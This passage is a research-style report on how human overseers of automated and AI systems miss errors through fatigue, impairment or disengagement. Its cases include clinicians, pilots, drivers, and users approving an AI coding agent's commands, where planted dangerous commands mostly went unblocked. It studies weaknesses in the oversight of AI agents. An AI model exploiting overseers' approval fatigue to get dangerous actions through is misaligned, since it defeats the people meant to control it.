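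The Wuhan doctors may have had heavier workloads, but none of the studies reports how tired its doctors were, and the published figures do not allow a fair comparison of workloads. The studies also defined "late" differently, which could matter. The Wuhan study restarted the clock at 1 p.m., so a doctor just back from lunch counted as early. In Montreal, a patient seen right after lunch might have been fourth on the list and counted as late, and in Denmark every afternoon patient counted as late. Mixing rested and tired doctors in this way could hide a decline at the end of each session. But it would tend to hide a decline among assisted doctors too, so it cannot account for the whole Montreal pattern.

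Chance may have played a part in the Montreal result. The fall among assisted doctors is clear, but the difference between their trend and the unaided doctors' trend is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.06 by a rough calculation from the published intervals. The Danish doctors used a detection system and showed no late decline, which is evidence against alert fatigue as a general rule.

A better study would give doctors a short reaction test before each session, randomly assign patients to time slots, and record every alert and what the doctor did next. If fatigue causes the decline, detection should fall most among doctors with slow reactions. If alert fatigue causes it, responses to alerts should fall even among doctors whose reactions are still quick. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis of Neoplasms*, a small study with two doctors, also recommends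 measuring fatigue with independent tools.

The colonoscopy evidence so far makes masking plausible but doesn't establish it. It does show how a decline could go unnoticed even when the AI fails to prevent it. In late sessions in Wuhan, doctors using only the detection system found adenomas in 14.7% of patients, slightly more than the 13.7% that unaided doctors found when fresh. In Montreal, the late rate with AI (39.9%) was about the same as the early rate without it (39.4%). A hospital that still judged its doctors by the pre-AI standard would think they were performing normally at the end of the day. To detect the decline, it would have to compare early and late patients who were all examined with AI, which takes hundreds of patients.

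### One pilot alone in cruise

A doctor who uses AI in a colonoscopy still has to steer the instrument. An airline pilot has much less to do during cruise, mostly monitoring a conventional autopilot. European rules require two pilots on large passenger aircraft, but manufacturers have approached the regulator, EASA, about letting one rest during cruise while the other flies alone.

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues tested the idea for EASA in an Airbus A320 simulator (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, 2025). Five crews of two arrived at 3 a.m. after sleeping less than four hours on average. At 6:30 the first officer settled down to sleep in his cockpit seat and the captain took over alone.

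Two of the crews completed the planned two and a half hours. Their captains' average sleepiness rose from 5 at the start of the session to 8.5 after an hour and a half alone, on a nine-point scale where 8 means sleepy and making some effort to stay awake. By then their boredom had reached 6 out of 7, and they rated their workload at the bottom of its scale. Across all five crews, four captains reported high fatigue while flying alone.

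Several captains believed they had fallen asleep for a few seconds at a time. The researchers could not confirm this because only the resting pilots wore sleep sensors. The flight path would not have confirmed it either, since an autopilot in cruise keeps the aircraft on course whether or not the captain is awake.

For the other three crews, the researchers interrupted the rest period after 67 minutes. Air traffic control announced that the destination airport had closed, the captain had to wake the first officer, and three minutes later an engine caught fire. The first officers were at risk of sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking, but these crews pressed the fire button after an average of 1.0 minutes, compared with 0.9 minutes for the crews whose first officers had been awake for about an hour. They took longer to clear the fire warning, mainly because one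 crew needed 11 minutes, but that step was not urgent.

One of the woken first officers did not consider himself fit to act, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. The crew still completed every step, so a list of completed actions would look much like any other crew's. The researchers used video to see who had done what. Here a colleague made up for the unfit pilot, but a machine doing so would have the same effect on the record.

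The arrangement depends heavily on the pilot who stays awake. In a companion experiment, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) barred the returning pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, to let sleep inertia pass. Under such a rule, a captain who has been fighting sleep would handle the first 15 minutes of an emergency alone. One captain in the A320 experiment said that the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

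The experiment is too small to show how often any of this would happen. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from the effects of the early start and the short night. The captains also had to do without coffee and snacks, which they would normally use to stay alert. Van Drongelen and colleagues found no study in the literature that adequately examined long periods alone in the cockpit.

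### Drowsy drivers and cars that steer

Driving studies provide better evidence that supervising automation makes people sleepy, because they compare the same people with and without automation. Flynn-Evans and colleagues ran three simulator studies with 59 participants, who each drove by hand for about 48 minutes and supervised a self-driving car for the same time. The researchers counted the slow rolling eye movements that occur as people fall asleep. Participants averaged 14.5 of these while supervising and 5.0 while driving in the first study, and 6.9 and 0.8 in the second. In the third study, where they listened to music of their choice, they averaged 5.8 and 0.8.

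After each drive, the participants took a five-minute reaction test. In the two studies without music, they had more than twice as many lapses of attention after supervising as after driving. With music there was no significant difference. The participants had followed their usual routines and slept about six hours a night, so the findings probably apply to many ordinary commuters.

Flynn-Evans and colleagues write that supervising automation "unmasks" sleepiness, meaning that the drivers were already short of sleep and that steering by hand had been keeping them alert. The word describes the effect on the driver accurately, but automation also keeps that sleepiness from showing in the car's movement.

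*Drowsiness Monitoring by Steering and Lane Data Based Features Under Real Driving Conditions* (Friedrichs and Yang, 2010) examined how well drowsiness can be detected from steering on real roads, using 204 drives from a Mercedes-Benz database that covered almost 53,000 kilometres. The drivers rated their own sleepiness every 15 minutes. Drowsy drivers make fewer small steering corrections, and they may also hold the wheel still and then correct suddenly, or weave within the lane. Sleepy drivers also tended to keep close to the right-hand edge, apparently because they feared drifting into overtaking traffic.

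The method worked less well on real roads than in simulators, because crosswinds and bumps also move a car and driving styles vary widely. Some drivers almost never left their lane, while others did so more than 50 times an hour. To allow for these differences, Friedrichs and Yang assumed that each driver was awake at the start of the trip and looked for changes from there. A driver who sets off exhausted would presumably give such a system a misleading starting point. The data also included few examples of severe drowsiness, because the experimenters had to stop a drive before it became dangerous.

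Steering was an imperfect sign of drowsiness even before cars could steer themselves, but it was useful enough for the European Union to base a safety rule on it. Since July 2024, all new cars, vans, lorries and buses sold in the EU have had to include a drowsiness warning system. According to an explanatory memorandum from the European Commission, the system must recognise the driving or steering pattern of a driver made less alert by fatigue.

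How much of that pattern remains depends on the kind of lane-keeping assistance. A system that only nudges the car back at the edge of the lane cuts short the drifts that a detector would otherwise record, while one that keeps the car centred takes over the small corrections as well. *The detection of drowsiness using a driver monitoring system* recommends cameras that watch the driver's face for this reason. *Driver Drowsiness Detection Based on Steering Wheel Data Applying Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Feature Selection* warns that a drowsy driver may be unable to take over when the automation reaches a situation it cannot manage and hands back control.

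In *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, Saito, Itoh and Inagaki tried to use steering to detect whether a driver was still supervising a car that steered itself. They designed their system for cars that keep to their lane automatically but require the driver to hold the wheel. If the driver's steering is about to take the car out of its lane, the system stops the drift but deliberately leaves the car half a metre inside the line. An attentive driver will steer back to the centre. If the driver does nothing for ten seconds, the system recentres the car and brings it to a stop, on the assumption that nobody is supervising.

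Twenty students tested the design for an hour after lunch, in a simulator room warmed to 26°C to make them sleepy. In some cases the system stopped the car as intended. But Saito and colleagues concluded that it did not identify drowsy drivers quickly or accurately enough, because drowsiness activated it only indirectly. The test begins only when the car is about to leave its lane. A driver who nods off with relaxed hands may never push the wheel hard enough to start the test, and the car will continue down the middle of the lane.

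## Impairment and incapacitation behind a working system

Impairment is reduced capacity from illness, alcohol, drugs, lack of oxygen or cognitive decline, and it becomes incapacitation when the person can no longer do the job. A driver who nods off will probably be fit to drive again after a good night's sleep, but a driver with early dementia will not. Better rosters can prevent much fatigue, but they cannot prevent a first epileptic seizure.

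In practice, the boundary between impairment and incapacitation is blurred. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024), written for EASA as part of its research on pilots flying alone in cruise, treats severe fatigue as a form of incapacitation. A sleeping pilot is as unable to manage the flight as one who has fainted.

### Sudden and subtle incapacitation

Roelen and colleagues place incapacitation on two scales, from partial to total and from subtle to obvious. They also distinguish sudden from gradual onset. A seizure typically causes total, obvious and sudden incapacitation. An illness that begins with nausea or chest pain may develop slowly enough for the pilot to tell a colleague.

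The UN's civil aviation agency defines subtle incapacitation as a mild and sometimes barely noticeable loss of alertness, with slower reactions, poorer judgement, and a preoccupation that may make the pilot miss important things. Lack of oxygen, mild depression, or a family crisis can cause it. In many of these cases, the pilot is impaired rather than strictly incapacitated, because they can still do part of the job.

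Subtle incapacitation is harder to notice because it may have no clear onset. The agency describes a confused or stubborn pilot who is physically capable and still replies when spoken to. He may not know that anything is wrong, or he may deny it, so a colleague has to overrule someone who insists that he is fine. In a 1971 simulation that Roelen and colleagues cite, detecting a subtly incapacitated pilot took 30 seconds to four minutes.

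Medical incapacitation occurs in flight up to 0.45 times per million flight hours, but there is no reliable figure for partial incapacitation because airlines and regulators do not collect reports of it systematically. Roelen and colleagues surveyed pilots through European airlines and unions and analysed 6,300 responses. On average, the pilots had taken control because of a colleague's total incapacitation once every 10,000 flight hours, and because of subtle incapacitation once every 1,667.

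These rates are probably much too high, since once every 10,000 hours is more than 200 times the medical figure. The pilots counted colleagues who had fallen asleep, the questionnaire did not define "subtle", and a few very high answers raised the averages. Still, the pilots reported taking over for subtle incapacitation about six times as often as for total incapacitation.

The survey also asked what had made pilots doubt that a colleague was fit to fly. Closed eyes were the most common answer, with 3,369 mentions, followed in order by yawning, a failure to respond, and inappropriate actions or reactions. A second pilot in the cockpit can see closed eyes whatever the autopilot is doing, but a pilot who is alone there has no such check.

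### The Lufthansa co-pilot

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 199 passengers and six crew. The 38-year-old co-pilot was responsible for flying the aircraft, and a conventional autopilot was engaged. At 10:31:30 UTC, the captain left the cockpit to use the lavatory. The two had just discussed the weather, and the co-pilot had seemed alert. He had a seizure 36 seconds after the captain left, according to *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024) by CIAIAC, Spain's air accident investigation body.

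In the next 46 seconds he unintentionally switched off a flight control computer, changed a weather radar setting and pushed the right rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons. The aircraft rolled by five degrees and turned by two, and the autopilot corrected both movements. He may have come close to disconnecting the autopilot, which takes a pedal force of between 450 and 500 newtons. Warnings went off in the cockpit, but he was alone and could not respond to them. About a minute and a half later, the aircraft made its next planned turn.

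At 10:34:51 an air traffic controller began calling the crew to transfer them to the next sector. Three calls went unanswered. When the controller contacted the neighbouring sector, another Lufthansa flight was calling in there, and that sector's controller at first addressed it by the silent aircraft's call sign. The first controller assumed that the silent aircraft had made contact.

The captain came back at 10:39:27 and entered the door code. When the door stayed shut, he thought he had mistyped the code or the co-pilot was busy. He tried four more times, and a cabin crew member called the cockpit on the intercom. At 10:41:52 he entered an emergency code, which unlocks the door after a delay unless someone inside prevents it. Before the delay ended, the co-pilot opened the door by hand. He was pale, sweating and moving strangely.

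By then the aircraft had flown for about ten minutes without either pilot supervising it. The captain took over, a doctor among the passengers treated the co-pilot, and the aircraft landed in Madrid about 20 minutes later. The seizure was the first sign of a neurological condition. The co-pilot had passed a medical examination nine months before, and Spanish aviation doctors told the investigators that such an examination could not have detected the condition before it caused symptoms.

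Lufthansa had required a member of the cabin crew to sit in the cockpit when a pilot stepped out, but dropped the rule after deciding that it did not make flights safer. CIAIAC found that a second person could have recognised the seizure quickly, alerted the crew and opened the door. It recommended that EASA tell airlines about the incident so that they could reassess the risk of leaving one pilot alone, but it did not recommend making a second person compulsory.

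The autopilot hid only the seizure's effect on the flight path. There were other signs, but the alarms sounded where nobody could act on them, and the controller and the captain both found innocent explanations for the silence. The steady flight path gave them no reason to doubt those explanations. By contrast, when a first officer became incapacitated just after take-off from Dublin in 2022, the captain was in the cockpit and took over, according to the Irish investigators' *Final Report* (AAIU, 2024).

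The passengers would not necessarily have been safer without the autopilot. CIAIAC found three other cases in European records in which a suddenly incapacitated pilot had moved the controls, and in two of them the autopilot disconnected. In all three, the other pilot was present and took over immediately. If the A321's autopilot had disconnected, the captain might have realised sooner that something was wrong, but he would still have been outside the locked cockpit door.

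### The Helios crash

On 14 August 2005, conventional automation hid the state of a whole crew for much longer. *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by the Greek investigators at AAIASB, describes a Boeing 737 that left Larnaca in Cyprus for Prague via Athens. The pilots had not noticed that the cabin pressure switch was set to manual, so the air in the cabin grew thinner as they climbed.

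A warning horn sounded at about 12,000 feet. The pilots did not realise what it meant, and the captain radioed the airline to report a take-off configuration warning and a problem with the equipment cooling. A ground engineer could not understand his messages and asked him to confirm that the pressurisation was set to automatic. The captain replied by asking where the cooling circuit breakers were.

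AAIASB considers that lack of oxygen was probably beginning to affect the pilots during these exchanges. If so, the captain showed subtle incapacitation, still talking and apparently trying to solve a problem. This is uncertain because a healthy pilot who had misunderstood the horn might also have asked about the wrong system. ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, investigated a case in which a pilot's speech and breathing changed in ways that suggested lack of oxygen. The aircraft then followed a path consistent with flying on autopilot without human intervention.

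The Helios captain's last radio exchange ended at 06:20. Three minutes later the aircraft levelled off at 34,000 feet, as cleared, and continued along its programmed route. Controllers in Cyprus called it repeatedly but got no answer. They mentioned this to a colleague in Athens by telephone, but the Athens radar controller said that nobody had told him. He thought he had already called the flight, but his first call was at 07:12. His screen showed the aircraft at the right altitude, on the right track and on time, with the correct identification code.

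Even then, the obvious explanation was a broken radio. Under international procedures, a crew that has lost radio contact stays at its last altitude and continues to the navigation point serving the destination airport. A healthy crew with a broken radio would therefore have flown just as the autopilot was flying. The difference showed only at 07:21, when the aircraft reached that point and did not descend.

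The aircraft flew over Athens and began circling. At 08:32 a fighter pilot reported that the captain's seat was empty and someone in the first officer's seat was slumped over the controls. A cabin attendant later entered the cockpit and tried to control the aircraft, but it was running out of fuel. It crashed at 09:03, killing all 121 people on board.

A second person in the cockpit might have helped on the Lufthansa flight, but could have helped here only with an oxygen mask. Roelen and colleagues observe that the known accidents involving incapacitation in two-pilot aircraft were cases of pilot suicide or of a common cause that disabled both pilots. The autopilot also kept the plane flying steadily for more than two and a half hours after the last radio exchange, which gave someone on board time to try to save them but made their situation look normal.

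The Lufthansa and Helios cases apply best to an AI agent that keeps working unless someone intervenes. Its overseer could be unconscious for a long time before the agent's behaviour revealed it. If a person has to approve each step, only subtle impairment is likely to stay hidden for long.

### Drunk and sleeping drivers

Police officers often recognise drunk drivers by their weaving, but a car that keeps itself in its lane would weave less. In November 2018, California Highway Patrol officers found a Tesla travelling at about 70 miles per hour near Redwood City with a driver who appeared to be asleep. He did not respond to their lights or siren. The officers suspected that the car's driver-assistance system was on, so they moved in front of the car and slowed down until it stopped behind them. They arrested the driver on suspicion of drunk driving.

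The officers could not confirm at the time that the system was engaged, and one arrest does not show how often drunk people rely on such systems. Flynn-Evans and colleagues did not test alcohol in their experiments on sleepiness, but automated steering should conceal a drunk driver's weaving much as it does a drowsy driver's. The size of the effect on real roads is uncertain, since a drunk driver may also override the system or fail to switch it on.

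Roelen and colleagues note that some cars stop themselves if the driver has not touched the wheel or pedals for a set time. This could detect a driver who has passed out, but a drunk driver who is still awake can keep touching the wheel.

### Cognitive impairment among doctors

Cognitive decline usually develops over years, and the person affected may have a long record of good work. *Age Is Just A Number* (McDaniel, Carrasco et al., 2025) reports that about 31% of licensed US physicians are 60 or older. A review quoted by the Association of American Medical Colleges found that average cognitive ability in the general population falls by more than 20% between ages 40 and 75. But people vary so much that a doctor's age is weak evidence of her ability.

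The best-known evidence comes from Yale New Haven Hospital, which began giving cognitive tests to clinicians aged 70 or over when they applied to renew their appointments. Cooney and Balcezak (2020), in *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing*, reported results for the first 141, 125 of them physicians. Eighteen, or about 13%, had deficits likely to impair their ability to practise independently. According to The Hospitalist, six of them retired and 12 agreed to work under close supervision. Another 24% or so had smaller abnormalities and were due to be retested within a year.

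Other figures are of the same order. *A rationale and framework for addressing physician cognitive impairment* (Del Bene, Geldmacher and colleagues, 2023) cites screening at six hospitals that found cognitive impairment in 14.4% of working physicians over 70. KFF Health News reports that results in Hartford, Connecticut, mirrored Yale's. *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* cites a higher estimate, that up to 28% of US physicians aged 70 and over with active licences have dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since mild impairment doesn't necessarily make a doctor unable to practise. Some licensed physicians also no longer see patients, and hospital screening would miss them.

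These figures do not measure how many patients were harmed. A low score on a memory test is a reason to doubt a doctor's competence, but it does not measure how many errors she makes at work.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Yale study sheds light on cognitive abilities of physicians over 70*, Cooney said that nobody had previously raised concerns with the hospital about any of the 18. Some of the cases were severe. *The Aging Clinician*, a JAMA Performance Improvement podcast with Cooney, describes several clinicians who had "profoundly affected cognition" without anyone having suspected it.

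This doesn't prove that colleagues never notice. If they had spotted other impaired doctors earlier, those doctors might already have retired, and the screening would find mostly the cases everyone had missed. Colleagues may also have noticed and kept quiet. Del Bene et al. describe doctors who are reluctant to report a colleague or don't know how to. Possible reasons include fear of being wrong and the power senior doctors hold.

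Doctors' own judgement is not a dependable substitute. In a survey of 1,000 surgeons cited by Del Bene and colleagues, only 58% said they would stop operating if they noticed a decline in their ability, and 38% said they had noticed one and carried on. The survey did not establish how large these declines were, and some may have been trivial. But when state health programmes refer doctors for testing, the doctors' descriptions of their abilities also often differ from the test results.

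Short screening tests can miss impairment. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a common one, is too easy to separate people at the top of the range. In one study of stroke patients, 59% of those with a perfect score were impaired on a fuller examination. Del Bene and colleagues also object to the usual practice of comparing a 70-year-old with other 70-year-olds, because a doctor can be normal for her age and still too slow for an emergency department. They are therefore testing 216 healthy physicians to establish how the profession typically performs.

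Most hospitals do not screen late-career physicians. *Older physicians may need attention to ensure patient safety* cites an estimate that about 5% of US hospitals have any programme for them. A federal discrimination lawsuit against Yale New Haven in 2020 has discouraged other hospitals from starting one. For now, hospitals rely largely on coworkers and patient complaints to discover an impaired doctor.

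### AI-written notes and decision support

Yale tested its clinicians between 2016 and 2019, before hospitals widely used generative AI to write notes, so such software played no part in the 18 going unreported. This weakens the claim that AI hides impairment colleagues would otherwise have discovered, at least for doctors like these. AI could still make detection rarer or later if it removes the signs that now reveal impairment in other doctors.

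This could plausibly happen with medical notes. An AI scribe records a consultation, picks out what seems clinically relevant and drafts a structured note for the doctor to check. A doctor with a failing memory who writes her own notes might leave out a symptom the patient mentioned ten minutes earlier, or record the wrong drug. With a scribe, both may appear correctly even though she remembers neither. If she asks the same question three times, the note would probably include the answer only once.

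Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, discuss the view that writing notes is part of clinical reasoning, because the writer has to bring the information together and see what is missing. If that is right, a note that a doctor wrote herself gives more evidence of how well she reasons than one she merely approved. They also give the opposing argument that relief from paperwork may leave doctors more attention for diagnosis and for listening. An impaired doctor might then perform better with an AI scribe, which would help her patients but also make her impairment harder to see.

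Decision support could have a similar effect on treatment by preventing errors that would otherwise have led to a complaint. If prescribing software corrects a doctor's dose before anyone else sees the order, it removes a sign of her decline, whereas an alert to the pharmacist would expose the mistake.

Many signs of impairment would still be visible with either kind of software. A nurse can see a doctor lose her way in a familiar procedure, and a patient can complain that the doctor asked the same question three times. A clinic that keeps its scribe's recordings would even have better evidence of repeated questions than it had before, if someone listened to them.

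AI-written notes or decision support could plausibly hide cognitive impairment in doctors, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Ursin and Salloch find that even the general effects of AI scribes still lack prospective controlled research. A hospital that already screens older doctors for cognitive impairment could begin to test the idea by giving experienced clinicians unlabelled notes from doctors who passed and doctors who failed, some written with a scribe and some without. If scribes mask impairment, the clinicians should find it harder to identify the impaired doctors from the notes written with a scribe.

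## Disengagement by overseers who are still capable

Disengaged overseers are rested, healthy and expert, but they miss errors because they do not examine the work. Like the expert who skims AI drafts, they would find an error if someone warned them that there was one. The doctors with cognitive deficits at Yale New Haven, by contrast, could not have fixed the problem by trying harder.

### Fatigue, complacency and justified trust

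A disengaged overseer can still examine the work but doesn't, whereas a fatigued overseer is less able to examine it. The two conditions often occur together, since dull monitoring also makes people sleepy. But a warning should almost completely restore the rate at which a bored overseer catches errors, while an exhausted overseer's rate should recover only partly.

Complacency is a belief that the system works well enough to need little checking. It often leads to disengagement, but people also stop checking because the work bores them or because nobody acts on their corrections, so even an overseer who thinks poorly of a system can approve its output without reading it.

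Justified trust is harder to separate from disengagement, because both lead people to check less. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident in its prediction. The best policy for that task was to automate those cases, so some of the effort people saved was probably not worth making.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) defines effective oversight as recognising when something needs closer evaluation and re-engaging at that moment. By this standard, an overseer may relax as long as she notices when she needs to re-engage.

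Their interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI suggest that people often relax their attention but don't manage to raise it again when they need to. One participant checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another said he would not directly use AI output for a high-value task, which seems a sensible way to ration attention. But a third said that when she was busy she might not notice she had stopped thinking, and a fourth realised this had happened only when the AI cited a nonexistent article.

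### The expert who skims

An expert who begins to skim after approving several hundred good drafts in a month is a hard case for the definition. He could say he has earned the right to skim because the system is almost always right.

His evidence that the drafts are reliable is weaker than it feels. Suppose he read 300 drafts carefully and found no errors. Even if he would have recognised any error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. If he then skims the next 300 and sees nothing wrong, he learns very little, because he would probably have missed any error. His confidence can still keep growing with every approval.

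Whether skimming is reasonable also depends on how much harm an error would do. If careful reading takes a minute per draft, the system makes an error in 1% of drafts and he catches 80% of the errors, he spends about two hours for each error he catches. That is worth spending to keep a dangerous painkiller from a patient with kidney disease, but it is a long time to spend correcting a misspelt street name. He might therefore be right to skim appointment reminders and wrong to skim advice about drugs.

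The clinic also relies on his review. If he told his manager that he now reads only the drafts that mention medication, the clinic could accept this or assign someone else to the rest. If he instead clicks "approve" on every draft, including those he hasn't read, the clinic wrongly believes that someone is checking them all. So he is disengaged when he stops examining work that others rely on him to examine, even if he is right to trust the system. The job itself may be at fault, since a rule that makes an expert read hundreds of near-perfect reminders a week is probably a bad one, and skimming is an understandable response to it.

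### Heart sounds and a failing AI

An experiment on this problem has to show that the overseers were capable when they failed. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) came close in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what the participants were told was an AI system that had been 96% accurate in validation.

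In fact the researchers had edited the recommendations so that the system got steadily worse. It was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. With only two possible answers, 50% is no better than chance. In the last ten cases the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was badly wrong.

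Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they gave an answer. The other half listened, gave their own answer, saw the recommendation and could then revise. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they see the machine's answer. It also let the researchers measure the unaided performance of those 24 people in every block.

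Assisted accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake meant agreeing with the AI. Participants therefore caught 58.33% of the AI's errors and missed more than four in ten.

Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the same period. In the last three blocks, assisted participants did better than the AI alone but worse than the unaided baseline, so they would have done better without its advice. The people who judged first could still classify heart sounds about as well as at the start, but they then gave up some of their correct answers.

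In the first block, participants made the opposite mistake and rejected correct answers. The AI was right 90% of the time and the participants only 81.45%, so they must have overturned at least 9% of its correct answers, even if they caught none of its errors. They could not reliably tell when to trust the AI, either when it was working or when it was failing.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

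### Why judging first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues expected people who formed their own view first to be better at resisting bad advice. In the last block, however, that group was right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the p-value for that gap is about 0.09 by a rough calculation. Judging first did not provide the expected protection, but this evidence is too weak to conclude that it does harm.

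Judging first makes people examine the case, but they still have to decide whom to believe when they disagree with the machine. Deferring was reasonable given what these participants had heard about it. Suppose a physician classifies 80% of recordings correctly, the AI classifies 96% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 22% of recordings, and the AI will be right in about 86% of those disagreements, so the physician should usually defer to it.

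How often she and the AI disagree ought to change her mind. She would disagree on half of the recordings with an AI that is no better than a coin toss, and on 80% with one that is always wrong. The participants who judged first faced each of these disagreements directly. But a run of disagreements can mean that either the AI or the physician is failing, and the procedure never showed participants the right answer.

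The participants seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their own first answers fell across the blocks, although the answers got no worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the system.

The people who judged first only partly fit the definition of disengagement, because they examined each recording but didn't ask whether the system still deserved its reputation. A clinic that makes doctors record their own diagnosis first can therefore be sure that they have looked at the case, but not that they will correct the AI.

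The experiment has other limits. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced physicians, so "physicians" describes the sample loosely. They worked in a quiet room, without a patient or any other clinical information. The AI always got worse in the same order, so its decline coincided with time passing. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since unaided accuracy held up, but 24 people are too few to rule out a small drop. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. Real systems usually fail less completely, which would make the failure harder to notice but also less damaging.

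### AI-trained doctors and flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who, unlike the heart-sound participants, had been trained to work with AI. All had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use ordinary reference materials and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

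The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the doctors and inserted deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

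These averages probably understate the effect of a single bad recommendation. Only half of the cases in the flawed group contained an inserted error, so if those cases account for the whole gap, the gap among them would be about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some doctors may not have seen the errors.

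Both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show that flawed advice is worse than none. Part of the gap may come from help that the second group did not get. The trial also cannot show whether the doctors skimmed the advice, since a plausible wrong diagnosis can persuade even a careful reader. It does show that doctors were still vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of AI training that covered such errors.

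Clinical experience seems to offer more protection, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but they had few experienced participants and most were not heart specialists.

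### The price of vigilance

A conscientious expert may stop checking a system's output even when he knows that the system sometimes errs. Bastani and Cachon use an economic model to explain why money alone is a poor remedy. Careful reading takes effort on every case but changes the result only when the system has made an error.

In Yin and colleagues' version, the employer cannot observe effort and can pay only for correct results. An overseer who makes no effort submits whatever the AI produced. Suppose the AI errs with probability *p*, and effort costs the overseer *k* per case and lets her correct an error with probability *q*. If she earns a bonus *R* for each correct result, effort raises her expected pay by *Rpq*. A purely self-interested overseer will make the effort only if this increase is at least *k*, so the bonus must be at least *k*/(*pq*).

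In an invented example, reading a draft takes a clinic's doctor $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors. Each error that gets through costs the clinic $10,000.

| System's error rate | Harm that reading prevents, per draft | Bonus needed per correct draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $800 | $12.50 |
| 1% | $80 | $125 |
| 0.1% | $8 | $1,250 |

In every row, reading prevents far more harm than the $1 of effort it costs. But almost every draft ends up correct whether she reads it or not, so the clinic pays the bonus almost every time. At an error rate of 1%, it would pay nearly $125 per draft to prevent $80 of harm, so letting the errors through would save it money. Wharton calls this the human-AI contracting paradox, in which organisations may rationally give up oversight that is worth having.

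Random spot checks do not solve the problem. If the clinic checks one draft in ten and pays the bonus only for those drafts, the bonus has to be ten times as large. Comparing several overseers' work does not solve it either, because Yin and colleagues' general proof covers any payment that depends only on whether results were correct.

The argument relies on pay never falling below zero. If a clinic could fine the doctor $125 for each error she let through, it would give her the same incentive at little cost. Few employers can take such sums from wages, but malpractice suits and the loss of a licence work somewhat like fines. How strongly they deter her depends on how likely someone is to trace an error back to her. The model also leaves out concern for patients, which leads many doctors to read carefully.

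Paying for planted errors works because the employer decides how often they occur. If one draft in 20 contained a planted error and the doctor earned $25 for each one she caught, she would earn an average of $1 per draft by reading, however reliable the system became.

### Approving what an agent does

Many AI agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, so the people who supervise them may have to choose between reading and skimming hundreds of times a day. The user is also trying to get her own work done, which makes her both worker and overseer, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. After many such prompts she may develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention. This can happen even if she isn't tired, as with the alert fatigue suspected in Montreal.

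In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect overseer will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. Override rates and review times can therefore serve only as warning signs. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they can object. But they may have rejected a plan only because they wanted something different, and a plan is easier to judge than a line of shell code.

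Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned from a vendor, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, although testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. Repetition cannot explain most of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

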